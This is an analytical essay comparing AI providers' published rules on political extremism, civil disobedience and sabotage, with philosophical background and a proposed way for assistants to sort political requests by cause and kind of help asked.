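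The rule does not apply to the communist preparing for a debate or the referendum campaigner, because neither agenda promotes violence. But it prohibits the model from writing a poster that celebrates the attack on the government office, at least if the attack served an extremist cause.

Mixed agendas are harder to judge. In 1985 the ANC's agenda included equal rights for all South Africans and an armed struggle to win them. An essay praising the Freedom Charter therefore praises part of an agenda that also promoted violence. OpenAI surely did not mean to forbid that essay, but whether it is allowed depends only on the model's judgement.

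Several other rules affect political requests. One at the same fixed level forbids hateful content directed at protected groups. It would block a leaflet from the referendum campaigner that called the minority vermin, but perhaps not one that argued in sober legal language that only believers should be citizens. Another of the February 2025 rules forbade helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views", which limits methods and applies to moderates too.

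OpenAI also has rules for text that users supply. As Mowshowitz summarises the February 2025 version, the model could translate, summarise or otherwise transform most kinds of disallowed content if the user had provided it. This covered dangerous information, personal data, erotica and gore, but not sexual content involving minors. The reasoning is that users gain little new from a text they already have.

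The extremism rule was not part of that scheme, so it was unclear whether a model could translate an Islamic State recruitment speech. A court interpreter and a propagandist might both ask for the same translation, which would help the propagandist reach a new audience. A summary would serve most honest purposes and be much less useful as propaganda, but the interpreter needs the full text.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model should be objective by default on contested politics, and that only an explicit instruction can override this. The model should therefore not shift towards a user's views because of hints about who they are, but a user who explicitly asks for a one-sided speech in favour of abolishing private property can get one. OpenAI has also promised never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

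OpenAI's Model Spec discourages lecturing and gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it would violate the Spec by first asking the user to justify the business ethically. By the same reasoning, it should help a secessionist write a campaign plan without first asking them to justify secession.

The strongest language about peaceful threats to equal rights is in the introduction to the Model Spec, where OpenAI lists its "red-line principles". It commits to keeping its models from being used for persecution, for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Ending a minority's citizenship looks like large-scale exclusion. But the introduction describes the company's goals and commitments, and the direct instructions to the model come after it. OpenAI has therefore made a commitment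 about nonviolent extremism that its rule on extremism doesn't implement.

OpenAI later added principles for users under 18, and on 29 October 2026 it published a broader revision. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with its predecessor and found the red lines unchanged and the levels of authority fundamentally the same. He also found that OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on privacy and on breaking applicable laws. The emphasis on applicable laws could matter a good deal for political speech, since a call to overthrow the state by force is lawful in most American settings and may be a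 crime in Britain.

### Anthropic, from banning advocacy to banning deception

Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed its rules on ordinary politics more than its rules on violence. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade customers to promote "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" and banned lobbying. Read literally, the policy applied equally to radicals and moderates, since it stopped a communist from getting help with a debating speech and a centrist from getting help with a letter to a legislator about bus fares.

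Anthropic dropped these bans in September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found the blanket bans an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. The company kept restrictions on political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted individual voters.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the policy no longer explicitly bans personalised voter targeting. Instead, it has a new section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake accounts, invented organisations and hidden sponsors. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that the company had already forbidden such campaigns in rules spread across several sections. It also says that the company had caught state media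 outlets and propaganda offices using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. An assistant that wrote posts in the voices of fifty invented political scientists would break the new section regardless of what the posts argued.

The rules on extremism are in a section headed "Do Not Incite Violence or Hateful Behavior". Anthropic forbids customers to use its products to:

- incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism, terrorism or hateful behaviour
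- provide material support for organisations or individuals associated with any of these
- facilitate or promote violence or intimidation against "individuals, groups, animals, or property"
- engage in or promote discrimination based on protected attributes such as race, religion or caste

Anthropic's rule against "material support" used to ban content that would "depict support" for extremist organisations. That wording could have caught a novelist writing a scene in which a character joins a terrorist group. The new wording is better because it covers help rather than depiction, but Anthropic borrowed the phrase from American law without its limits, such as the requirement that the government has designated the group. The rule covers anyone "associated with" violent extremism or hateful behaviour and does not define association, so it could stop a lawyer from using Claude to draft an asylum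 appeal for a former militant.

### What "property" means for sabotage

Anthropic's rule includes property, so it counts sabotage as violence even when nobody is hurt or endangered. Smashing machines in an empty arms factory would break the rule, and so would the suffragettes' window-breaking and the ANC's early attacks on installations. British terrorism law requires the damage to be serious, but Anthropic sets no threshold, so its rule could cover slashing a tyre.

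Two other sections go further. Anthropic forbids interfering with military bases, which covers a raid like the one on RAF Brize Norton even if the activists only sprayed paint. It also forbids facilitating the "destruction or disruption" of critical infrastructure, including transport systems. A climate group might break that rule by asking Claude for a flyer for a peaceful road blockade. If the blockade is illegal, the group would also break the general ban on using Claude to violate the law.

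There are good reasons to refuse help with sabotage. It is a crime nearly everywhere, and someone who sets fire to a building can't be sure that it is empty. But Anthropic forbids people to "promote" violence against property as well as to facilitate it. An opinion article defending Palestine Action's break-ins arguably promotes them, and so does a school essay arguing that the suffragettes were right to break windows. A better rule would forbid calls to commit sabotage and help with planning it, but let people argue about whether it can be justified.

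OpenAI's extremism rule does not mention property, so whether a broken window counts as "violence" depends on how its models interpret the word. This is more lenient toward students, but it makes the models' responses harder for everyone else to predict.

### Anthropic's constitution

The usage policy addresses customers, but Anthropic also publishes a long document for Claude itself, which it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version asks Claude to serve people across political divides much as a mediator or civil servant would. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be willing to make the best case for positions it does not hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. Anthropic warns against false balance where the facts are clear. Its *An update on our election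 safeguards* (2026) describes a similar aim of giving comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers on political topics.

The constitution also asks Claude not to help anyone seize or keep power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gain power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check it, and whether they act openly. Anthropic wrote this mainly with coups and similar seizures of power in mind, but it is also useful for judging peaceful politics. If a party wins a fair election and then wants to outlaw its rivals, it has gained power fairly but would remove elections as a check on that power. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to capturing the difference between a nonviolent extremist and a radical.

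### Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek

Other companies' rules differ mostly in how detailed they are. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 forbids facilitating violent extremism or terrorism. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm. Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama 4 models list violence and terrorism among the illegal activities that users may not promote or plan. Meta can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers, so the ban works more like a contract than a filter.

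xAI, which makes Grok, had the loosest wording. Its policy of January 2025 told people to use the service as they saw fit, provided that they obeyed the law and did not harm anyone. Microsoft was much more specific in its code of conduct for business customers of the Azure OpenAI service, which banned praise or support for terrorist organisations, individual terrorists and violent terrorist ideologies.

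In China the government sets the main rule. DeepSeek, like other companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public, has to follow the Interim Measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. These forbid content that promotes terrorism or extremism, as well as content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, even if it doesn't call for violence. The same article therefore covers both a terrorist and a peaceful secessionist, who is a radical by the definitions used here. The Chinese rule mainly protects the state, unlike the American companies' rules, which are mainly meant to protect people from violence.

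The two most detailed sets of rules compare as follows:

| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Anthropic's Usage Policy (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does it instruct? | The model | Customers |
| What does it forbid? | Praising, endorsing or aiding extremist agendas that promote violence | Promoting violent extremism, or giving material support to those associated with it |
| Does it define extremism? | No | No |
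| Does it cover damage to property? | The extremism rule does not mention it | Yes, with no minimum |
| Does it cover peaceful campaigns against a minority's rights? | Only if the content is hateful, or through the red line on exclusion | Yes, as promoting discrimination |
| Does it cover peaceful campaigns to end party competition? | Perhaps, through the red line on civic participation | Only if they use deception, intimidation or disruption |
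| Can customers get an exemption? | No | Some government customers can, by contract |

### Whether to define extremism

Neither company defines extremism, which is a defensible choice. Scholars have not agreed on a definition, and publishing one would encourage people to word their requests around it. A capable model has also been trained on thousands of uses of the word and can usually identify which one fits.

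But people use "extremist" in conflicting ways. Some apply it to anyone far from the political centre, and a model that learns this sense will scrutinize a communist more than a mainstream politician who wants to strip people of their rights. OpenAI's rule reduces this problem by covering only agendas "that promote violence", and Anthropic's does the same by specifying "violent extremism". The companies may not need to define extremism if they define violence carefully, but neither has done so.

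An undefined term is worse for users when a company acts on suspicion. Anthropic used to act against customers when it learned that they had broken the policy. As Rijo points out, it may now act if it suspects they have, although it has added warnings as a milder response than suspension. A historian of the IRA, for example, can't easily predict what would make the company suspicious.

### Views, agendas or acts

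A drafter also has to choose what the rule forbids. A ban on views would stop the assistant from defending certain opinions in any setting. Such a ban is easy to state, and it would prevent the assistant from writing an elegant defence of racial separatism. But it would also stop a student from getting the strongest version of an argument to answer it. The provider would also have to keep a list of forbidden opinions and defend every entry.

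OpenAI's rule covers the agendas of violent groups, so it catches a recruitment post that never mentions violence but draws readers into a group that practises it. A ban on violent statements would miss that post. The drawback is that people often share parts of an agenda with violent groups. Lord Reed's distinction between supporting a united Ireland and supporting the IRA would be a useful addition to OpenAI's rule because it clarifies which part of the agenda matters.

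Anthropic's wording puts more weight on acts such as inciting, facilitating and giving material support. Acts are easier to identify than agendas, and the rule can apply to every cause in the same way. But the list also includes "promote", which brings back much of the uncertainty about opinions because it can mean either recruiting for a cause or merely praising it.

Most people with extremist opinions never hurt anyone, so a rule should be based on acts rather than opinions. A request for help with an attack or with recruiting attackers is dangerous whatever the user believes. The rule also needs to address propaganda, which a drafter could define as material made to persuade others to commit, support or imitate violence. That definition would cover a poster celebrating an attacker but not an essay about the suffragettes.

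### Whether to use government lists

Government lists offer certainty. In 2016, Microsoft defined terrorist content on its online services by reference to groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. A customer can look up the list, and the company doesn't have to decide for itself who is a terrorist. An American company can't ignore the US list anyway, because of the law on material support.

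OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules on extremism do not name a list of banned groups, and Meta's troubles with its own list suggest that they are right not to rely on one. But both companies' rules still bring in lists indirectly, through the law. Anthropic forbids customers to violate the laws of their jurisdiction, and the February 2025 Model Spec barred the model from producing illegal content. In Britain, both rules bring in the government's list of proscribed groups. If the UK Supreme Court quashes the ban on Palestine Action, the effect of these policies on British users will change immediately, even if neither company edits them.

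A drafter could state explicitly that the assistant should use lists of designated groups only to refuse to work for those groups and to warn users when supporting a group may be a crime where they live.

### Written rules or the model's judgement

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* makes the fullest argument for written rules. It grants that a very capable model might work out the right behaviour from a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". But people disagree about values, and intelligence doesn't settle which trade-off is right. With only that instruction, the model would decide what to refuse, and the public could not debate those decisions. Published rules also let outsiders tell whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake. A chat rarely reveals the user's situation or intentions, so a rule can make answers more consistent where the model would otherwise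 have to guess.

These arguments are especially strong for politics. If an assistant helps a nationalist but declines to help a separatist, the separatist should be able to find out whether the provider intended that. OpenAI acknowledges, though, that its public Model Spec may not include every detail.

Anthropic's constitution gives more weight to judgement. It sets a few absolute prohibitions for the gravest harms and otherwise explains its reasons, in the hope that Claude will apply them to unforeseen cases. Anthropic concedes that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. But it worries that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where the rule makes no sense may learn something broader and worse about itself, for instance that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. By the same logic, a model trained to refuse whenever a banned group's name appears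 might learn to treat users who discuss politics as suspects.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest revision has widened the difference between the two companies. He also criticises many of its new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. That criticism matters for extremism because almost every company can agree that its model should not write a recruitment video for the Islamic State. An example about an essay defending sabotage, or a polite leaflet against equal citizenship, would show much more clearly where the boundary lies.

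In practice both companies mix the two methods, and a drafter probably should too. A fixed rule suits requests for help planning violence, because exceptions are rare and a mistake can kill people. Political conversation is better handled by judgement guided by published examples, because context matters a lot and a poor answer usually does little harm.

### The gap around nonviolent extremism

The case of the referendum campaigner shows that these policies barely address nonviolent extremists. If the leaflet politely asks people to vote to end the minority's equal citizenship and makes no false claims, OpenAI's extremism rule does not apply, and its rule on hateful content may not either. Anthropic's policy forbids the leaflet because it promotes religious discrimination.

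Suppose another user wants a leaflet for a referendum to abolish every party but one. The change would take away everyone's right to organise an opposition, but it does not single out a religion or race, so Anthropic's ban on discrimination does not clearly apply. Anthropic's section on undermining democratic processes covers deception, intimidation and interference with voting, and an honest campaign for the referendum involves none of these. Only the constitution's passage on legitimate power gives Claude a reason to hesitate.

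The ban on discrimination is also too broad in places. In disputes over caste quotas in India and affirmative action in the United States, each side accuses the other of discrimination. A model that applied the rule literally would have to decide which side was right before it could help either.

A company could deliberately leave nonviolent extremism out of its policy, because many countries allow peaceful campaigns against equal rights and a company that refuses to help with them is influencing a vote. Or it could forbid all help with campaigns against equal rights, on the ground that it has no duty to help people who would take away their neighbours' citizenship. This ban is easier to defend if it names specific rights, such as citizenship, the vote, worship and the freedom to organise, than if it relies on "discrimination" or "hate".

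A middle option is a rule that treats discussion and production differently. The assistant would explain the campaigner's position, debate it and help the campaigner understand the law, but would not write the leaflet. Whichever rule a company chooses, it should publish that rule with the courteous leaflet as a worked example, so that the campaigner and the minority can both see how the assistant will treat them.

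## Sorting requests, from lawful advocacy to attack planning

A student who wants to know how racist leaflets persuade people and an activist who wants to write one may begin with the same question. The assistant can't tell which of them is asking, and political beliefs are a poor predictor of who will hurt someone. But the request shows what the user wants the assistant to produce, so it should sort by that first and consider the user's beliefs only where they would change the answer's effect.

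### Reading the request

Most political requests ask an assistant to do one or more of six things:

- explain what a movement believes, why it grew or what the law says
- argue for a position
- recruit people to a group or an action
- organise people who have already joined, for example with a budget or a route for a march
- threaten somebody
- plan how to injure people or wreck property

One message can contain several kinds of request. If a user asks for a history of a militant group with a sign-up form at the end, the assistant can write the history and decline the form.

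It also matters who could be harmed, and how directly. An essay against landlords could lead to a landlord losing a house only if its readers agreed with it, joined a campaign and won an election. A letter telling one landlord that the writer knows where her daughter goes to school frightens her as soon as she reads it. An assistant can usually help more freely when its text could lead to harm only through the choices of many other people. The exception is a proposal so harmful that a free vote would not make it acceptable.

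An assistant should judge intent from the conversation, not from the user's religion, dialect or cause. OpenAI illustrates this with two requests about a spherical bomb. The assistant should answer a user who only asks for the bomb's volume, because this is a geometry problem. It should refuse a user who says they want the volume in order to buy enough explosives, even though the formula is in any textbook, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

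OpenAI also forbids its models to ask about users' intentions to decide whether to refuse. That seems right, since dangerous users would lie and the question might make honest ones feel accused. An assistant can still ask who will hear a speech, because it needs to know the audience to write a good speech. When a word such as "resistance" could mean a strike or a bombing, the assistant can write about the strike.

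The assistant also has to consider how much its answer adds to what the user could already get. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists this as a factor to weigh, along with the probability and severity of harm, and gives freely available information as an example. But this factor justifies supplying facts more than it justifies producing new material. A user can find the arguments for theocracy in any large library, but an assistant that quickly turned them into ten speeches for ten congregations would spare the user the work of writing them.

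### Swapping the ideology

Before answering, the assistant should replace the cause in the request with an opposing one and check that its answer stays the same. OpenAI has a simple version of this rule for marking homework, under which a proof should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The rule is harder to apply to political requests because causes differ in more than their names.

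In May 1961 thirteen Black and white activists, the Freedom Riders, left Washington by bus to defy segregation rules in the American South. The philosopher Delmas (2018) recounts in *A Duty to Resist* that Klansmen in Alabama firebombed one of the buses and held its doors shut. Delmas also notes that white southerners who fought integration were resisting a law they thought unjust. Carelessly swapping one side for the other would treat them as equivalent.

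A careful swap changes the cause in a request but keeps the means, the target and the effect on other people's rights the same. An assistant would then give a segregationist who wanted to protest peacefully on a bus the same answer as a Freedom Rider, and would treat a plan to burn a bus the same way whether it came from a Freedom Rider or a Klansman. A county clerk's peaceful refusal to register Black voters would not be a fair swap for either request, because it denies other people the vote.

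The check is also useful for providers' own examples. OpenAI wants its models to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, while acknowledging that his regime killed millions. OpenAI should treat a request for the same essay about Hitler the same way, or be able to explain the difference.

The swap only catches inconsistency. An assistant that refused every political request would pass it, so the check can't replace the other questions.

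### Responses by cause and request

The columns in this table describe the cause the answer would serve, judging by what the user has said. The assistant doesn't have to guess what sort of person the user is.

| Request | Radical cause | Nonviolent extremist cause | Violent extremist cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain | Answer fully | Answer fully | Answer fully, but without usable instructions for violence |
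| Argue | Write it, one-sided if the user wants | Write the best case for study or debate, but not campaign material | Discuss whether violence can be justified, but don't praise attacks or call for them |
| Recruit | Help, and mention any legal risk | Decline | Decline |
| Organise | Help with lawful action; for peaceful lawbreaking, explain the law and help keep people safe | Explain the rules on permits, parties and elections, but don't run the campaign | Decline, but help anyone who wants to leave |
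| Threaten | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Plan violence or sabotage | Decline | Decline | Decline |

The user's cause matters little when an assistant decides whether to explain a movement, and not at all when the user asks for a threat or a plan for violence. An explanation is useful to everyone, including people who want to stop the movement, and a threat frightens its victim whatever the sender believes. The cause matters mainly when the assistant would be helping a movement to grow.

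### Four cases that violence mostly settles

If a student asks for a passionate essay arguing that workers should abolish the private ownership of industry through revolution, the assistant should write it. Philosophers usually define revolution as replacing a government by force, outside the constitution, but they also recognise nonviolent revolutions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Revolution*. On one reading, Marx did not try to justify revolution, but explained why it was bound to happen. The assistant should not write the essay if the student wants it to tell readers to arm themselves and attack factory owners. A libertarian who wants an equally passionate essay on abolishing taxes and the state should get the same help, with the same limit.

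If a secessionist asks for a pamphlet for an independence referendum, the assistant can write it and help with distribution. But if the draft says that speakers of the other language will lose their citizenship after independence, it needs more scrutiny because it also proposes taking rights from a group of people. A unionist pamphlet deserves the same help, and the same scrutiny if it proposes banning the separatist party.

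A user on the left calls the killer of a company executive a hero and wants a poem about the killer to print on T-shirts. The assistant can discuss what the company did and why the user is angry. It should decline to write the poem, because the poem would make a recent killing look admirable to people who might copy it. It should give the same answer if the victim were a judge, a doctor who performed abortions or a politician who supported immigration.

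How long ago the killing happened matters. An assistant can write a student a one-sided essay defending the monarchomachs, a group of writers in late sixteenth-century France who argued for killing tyrants, because hardly anyone will read it as an instruction.

If a right-wing user asks for a post recruiting armed volunteers to stop migrants near the border, the assistant should decline and explain what the law allows private citizens to do. The volunteers may not intend to shoot anyone, but they would carry guns to make people obey, so the post would recruit people to threaten violence. The assistant should give the same answer to a left-wing group that wants armed volunteers to stop deportation officers.

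### Rawls and peaceful lawbreaking

Many protesters break the law without hurting anyone. The American philosopher John Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, gave the best-known account of when this is acceptable. He defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. The protesters act openly, give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which shows the majority that they are sincere and still respect the law in general.

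Rawls also set conditions for justifying civil disobedience. The injustice should be serious and clear, preferably a violation of equal basic liberties, and normal appeals to the majority should already have failed. He thought people should not normally use civil disobedience against tax laws, because it is too hard to establish whether an economic policy is unjust. His theory applies only to a nearly just democracy, and he accepted that militant resistance is sometimes justified in other societies.

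According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, critics object that these conditions arbitrarily exclude causes such as the treatment of animals. Two of these critics, David Lefkowitz and Kimberley Brownlee, argue that protesters have a moral right to civil disobedience whether or not their cause is justified.

Rawls's definition of civil disobedience is more useful to an assistant than his conditions for justifying it. An assistant can often tell from a plan whether the protest will be open and peaceful and whether the protesters are ready to face arrest. But people disagree about which injustices are serious enough to justify breaking the law, and an assistant that decided this itself would end up helping the causes it found persuasive.

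Suppose a climate group wants to block a motorway and asks an AI assistant for a speech, a flyer and a plan. The blockade uses no violence, but it may still do harm; the legal philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that a roadblock on an important highway can have worse consequences than minor vandalism. A blockade also pressures people who have not been persuaded. Some philosophers think civil disobedience should rely on persuasion alone, while Martin Luther King came to believe that appeals to conscience also needed "some form of constructive coercive power".

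The assistant can write the speech, explain the likely criminal charges and help plan for safety, including stewards and an ambulance lane. It should not choose the spot where a blockade would cause the most disruption or work out how to stop the police from clearing it. The flyer is harder to judge because it recruits people to break the law. If the provider forbids all help with crime, the assistant has to refuse. If the provider leaves this to the model's judgement, the assistant could write a flyer that warns readers they may be arrested.

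Farmers who want to block the same motorway with tractors in protest at environmental rules should get identical help. Opponents of abortion who want to block a clinic's door are a different case, because they would stop particular people from seeing a doctor. The assistant should not help them do this, just as it should not help anyone keep people out of a polling station or a mosque.

A church that wants to shelter a family facing deportation fits Rawls's definition of civil disobedience only if it acts openly. Rawls called covert lawbreaking for reasons of conscience "conscientious evasion", and gave the example of people who secretly broke a fugitive slave law. The assistant can explain the law and tell the church about the American Sanctuary movement, which illegally helped Central American asylum-seekers in the 1980s. It can also draft a public statement, but it should not forge papers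 or invent a story for immigration officers. The assistant can give the same kind of help to a sheriff who refuses on principle to enforce a gun law.

### Damage to property

Philosophers disagree about whether damaging property is violence. Many say it is, either because they regard property as an extension of its owner or because they expect people who break things to go on to hurt someone. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought it lawful to kill a thief who had hurt nobody because, he argued, someone who would take away your liberty might take everything else.

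Others, including Delmas, treat property damage as a third category, neither violent nor nonviolent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more lenient view, in which minor damage can be nonviolent if it clearly relates to the protesters' message, as when pacifists hammer the nose cones of warheads.

An AI assistant should not help with sabotage just because it is nonviolent under the definition used here, which counts damage as violence only if it endangers people. Sabotage still harms the owner directly, and saboteurs can misjudge the danger. Activists who drive metal spikes into trees to prevent logging may injure whoever saws the trunk. People who disable a power grid can kill patients who depend on medical equipment.

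Delmas would permit much more than Rawls. Delmas uses the term "uncivil disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that is typically covert, evasive, anonymous, violent or deliberately offensive. Examples include the suffragettes who burned golf-course grass with acid and the French activists, led by the politician José Bové, who vowed to destroy genetically modified crops.

Philosophers commonly use four principles to argue that people should obey the law: a duty to support justice, fairness towards others, a duty to help people in danger, and the obligations of belonging to a political community. Delmas argues that in an unjust society the same principles can require people to break the law, sometimes uncivilly. If people have a duty to rescue others from danger, for example, they still have it when the law forbids sheltering them. Other considerations can outweigh a duty to resist, and it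 does not require heroic self-sacrifice.

The usual objection is that lawbreakers put their own judgement above a democratic decision. Delmas can reply that obeying an unjust law also has victims, and that most existing democracies are guilty of some serious injustice. But Delmas's argument justifies only people who are right about the injustice, and segregationists were also sure they were right. An assistant that relied on the argument would have to decide whose cause was just before deciding whom to help with a break-in. The argument is therefore a good reason to let users argue for sabotage, but a poor basis for helping them commit it.

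Suppose animal rights activists want to break into a laboratory at night and free the dogs. They may not fit Rawls's account, because their main aim is to end the animals' suffering rather than persuade the public. The assistant can write an opinion article defending such rescues, including the case for breaking the law. It can also explain how to report cruelty to an inspector. It should not help the activists get past security or write a call for volunteers to join the raid.

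An assistant should refuse to help someone break into an abortion clinic and wreck its equipment, just as it should refuse to help animal rights activists with a raid. If it would write an essay for animal rights activists arguing that such damage can be justified, it should also write one for a user who wants to defend damage to abortion clinics. Many people would find one of these essays far more offensive than the other, so the assistant needs to check that it treats the two requests alike.

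### Armed resistance to tyranny or occupation

A user writes that a foreign army occupies their town. They ask whether it would be right to join the armed resistance, then ask for a manifesto, and finally ask for help attacking a checkpoint. The user is considering violent extremism under a strict reading of the definitions, but many Western thinkers since Locke would accept that joining the resistance might be right.

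Locke defended revolution in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that people set up governments to protect their lives, liberty and possessions, so rulers hold power on trust. Rulers who try to take these things away break that trust and enter "a state of war with the people". Power then returns to the people, who may set up a new government. Locke thought they may also resist before the tyranny is complete, because it would be too late once they were enslaved.

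Locke expected the objection that this would encourage constant rebellion. He replied that people tolerate many mistakes and bad laws, and rise up only after "a long train of abuses". In his view, the real rebels are rulers who use force against the people they are supposed to protect. He compared blaming the resisters for the resulting bloodshed to telling honest people not to fight robbers because somebody might get hurt.

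Thomas Hobbes, writing a few decades earlier, allowed subjects to resist only to save themselves from imminent death, because he considered the collapse of government far more dangerous than Locke did. Immanuel Kant rejected revolution altogether. People disagree about what their rights are, and he thought nobody was entitled to force their own interpretation on others. In his view, only a public authority could settle such disputes rightfully, so rebels who destroyed that authority also destroyed the legal order.

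Many philosophers now discuss revolution in terms of just war theory, which sets several tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these raise particular problems for rebels:

- **Just cause.** The philosopher Allen Buchanan describes the clearest target as a "Resolute Severe Tyranny", a wholly undemocratic regime that persistently violates the basic human rights of much of its population and can't be reformed.
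- **Necessity.** Strikes, protest or civil disobedience might achieve the same result with less harm. Some political scientists have found that nonviolent revolutions are more likely to succeed than violent ones.
- **Proportionality.** Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that the loss of political rights alone cannot justify a war that kills people. Jeff McMahan replies that many lesser wrongs can add up to a great one.
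- **Rightful authority.** Rebels claim to act for the people, but a tyranny rarely lets the people choose representatives.
- **Conduct.** Even rebels with a just cause face the rule against attacking civilians.

The assistant should go through these arguments with the user and admit that the arguments may support armed resistance. Refusing to discuss them would keep people from thinking about a question that has changed history for better and for worse. Roberts (2026), reviewing Buchanan's *Ideology and Revolution*, describes the book's main aim as showing that revolutionary struggles against domination can drive moral progress.

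An assistant can write an essay arguing that occupied people may fight the soldiers occupying them, because that is political philosophy. It can also explain whom the laws of war protect, how to treat a wound and how to record abuses for a future trial. It should decline to write a manifesto that calls on readers to attack, and it should decline any request for help attacking a checkpoint.

The assistant should decline because it can't verify the user's account, and any armed movement can describe itself in Locke's terms. Many Confederates called their secession the Second American Revolution, although they were defending slavery. The assistant's answer also shouldn't depend on whether the occupying army belongs to an ally of the provider's home country.

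Under this policy, an assistant would have refused to help a member of the French Resistance plan an ambush in 1943. The policy can also favor states over rebels, because Anthropic may adapt its restrictions by contract for some government customers, while insurgents have no such option. Someone who knew all the facts would sometimes be right to help with an attack. But an assistant often has only one side's account, so if it agreed to help, it would sometimes help the wrong people kill without being able to tell.

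### Peaceful work for a banned group

A member of an armed separatist group's political wing asks an AI assistant to draft a ceasefire proposal. The government has listed the group as a terrorist organization. The draft would hurt nobody and might save lives, so a test based only on violence in the text would allow it. But in the United States, peaceful help given under a designated group's direction can be a serious crime.

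There are good arguments on both sides. Wars often end in negotiations, and a badly drafted proposal can fail for avoidable reasons. But the US Supreme Court's concern about making such groups look legitimate applies here too, and the group may use a ceasefire to rearm. The text of the proposal won't show whether it is more likely to help end the war or to give the group time to rearm.

Because the text reveals so little, the assistant should base its decision on the law. If the law forbids the work, the assistant should decline to draft anything for the group and suggest a lawyer. It can still explain how past ceasefires worked, because anyone may need to know that. It can also fully help a mediator or student who is writing a proposal independently of the group.

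An assistant that withholds information because of local law should also tell the user that the law is the reason, since the user might otherwise mistake a legal restriction for a judgement on their cause. OpenAI requires this of its models. If local law forces a model to omit something that OpenAI's own rules would allow, the model has to say what kind of information it left out and why.

A government may list one armed group but not a rival that has committed the same kinds of violence. The assistant could then lawfully help the rival but not the listed group. Treating them differently fails the ideology swap, but the inconsistency comes from the government's list, and the assistant should say so instead of inventing a moral difference between the groups. Anthropic's broader ban on material support avoids the inconsistency because it could cover both groups.

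### Taking rights away by law

A religious party asks an assistant to write a programme for a state governed by divine law. If unbelievers and women would keep equal rights, the programme is radical, and the assistant can write all of it, including strict laws on alcohol or trading on holy days. Any part that would take the vote away from unbelievers is nonviolent extremism.

A researcher on the right wants a policy paper on "remigration", a word that parts of the European far right use for the large-scale removal of immigrants. Governments already deport people who have no right to stay, and the assistant can help with a paper on doing this faster or on paying migrants who choose to leave. But some remigration proposals would also remove citizens because of where their families came from, which denies them equal citizenship.

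A test of violence can't settle these cases, because officials would carry out either plan after a lawful vote. Yet the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, and its victims are easy to identify. Probably the most contested question in the procedure is whether an assistant should write one-sided advocacy for such a plan.

People who think an assistant should argue for lawful proposals that violate equal rights worry that a provider influences a lawful vote by refusing. OpenAI regards a refusal to discuss a polarising topic as "a form of agenda". A student who has met only a feeble argument for theocracy will also have trouble answering a clever preacher. And somebody at the provider has to decide which proposals violate equal rights, and may misclassify a radical cause.

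The first argument against helping a peaceful campaign to take away people's rights is that its peacefulness does not benefit the people who would lose them. A provider also has no duty to help. And although the basic arguments are freely available, an assistant can adapt them to a hundred towns in an afternoon, which a small party could not do by itself.

Both sides have a point, but they mostly have different kinds of writing in mind. One-sided advocacy is useful when people read and test the argument, while the added danger comes mainly from slogans, leaflets and speeches ready to use in a campaign, especially in large numbers. So the assistant should write the strongest case as an essay or a debate speech, without insults or false claims, and include a sentence on what the proposal would do to the people affected. It should decline to write the campaign material.

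Users can get around this distinction by copying paragraphs from an essay into a leaflet. But it still denies the campaign an unlimited free supply of ready-made material, and the assistant can usually apply it by looking at the form of the text, without asking about the user's motives. Some proposals are too brutal for the assistant to argue for even in an essay. For example, OpenAI's models should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps and offer to discuss the history of religious persecution instead.

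Another, more everyday OpenAI example suggests how to handle a mixed document. A user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people, and the model writes it without the exclusion. Similarly, the assistant could write the religious party's chapters on schools and charity, leave out the one on taking the vote from unbelievers, and tell the party what it omitted. It could write the researcher's chapters on asylum procedure and voluntary return but not a plan for removing citizens.

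These answers should also apply to the left and to separatists. A socialist party that wants to take the vote from former factory owners should get its chapter on public ownership but not the one on disenfranchisement. An independence movement that would expel families who moved in from the rest of the country should get the same answer as the remigration researcher, even if it calls the expulsion decolonisation.

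## Answering a user who holds radical or extremist views

An assistant that has decided to write a communist's speech, or to decline a campaigner's leaflet, still has to decide whether to say anything about the views behind the request. Its options, from the least intrusive to the most, are:

1. Help as asked, without comment.
2. Add facts or counterarguments.
3. Question the reasoning, for example by asking what would happen to people who objected to the plan.
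4. State a boundary, so the user knows what it will and won't do.
5. Decline the request.
6. Point to human support, such as a friend, a counsellor or an organisation that helps people leave violent groups.

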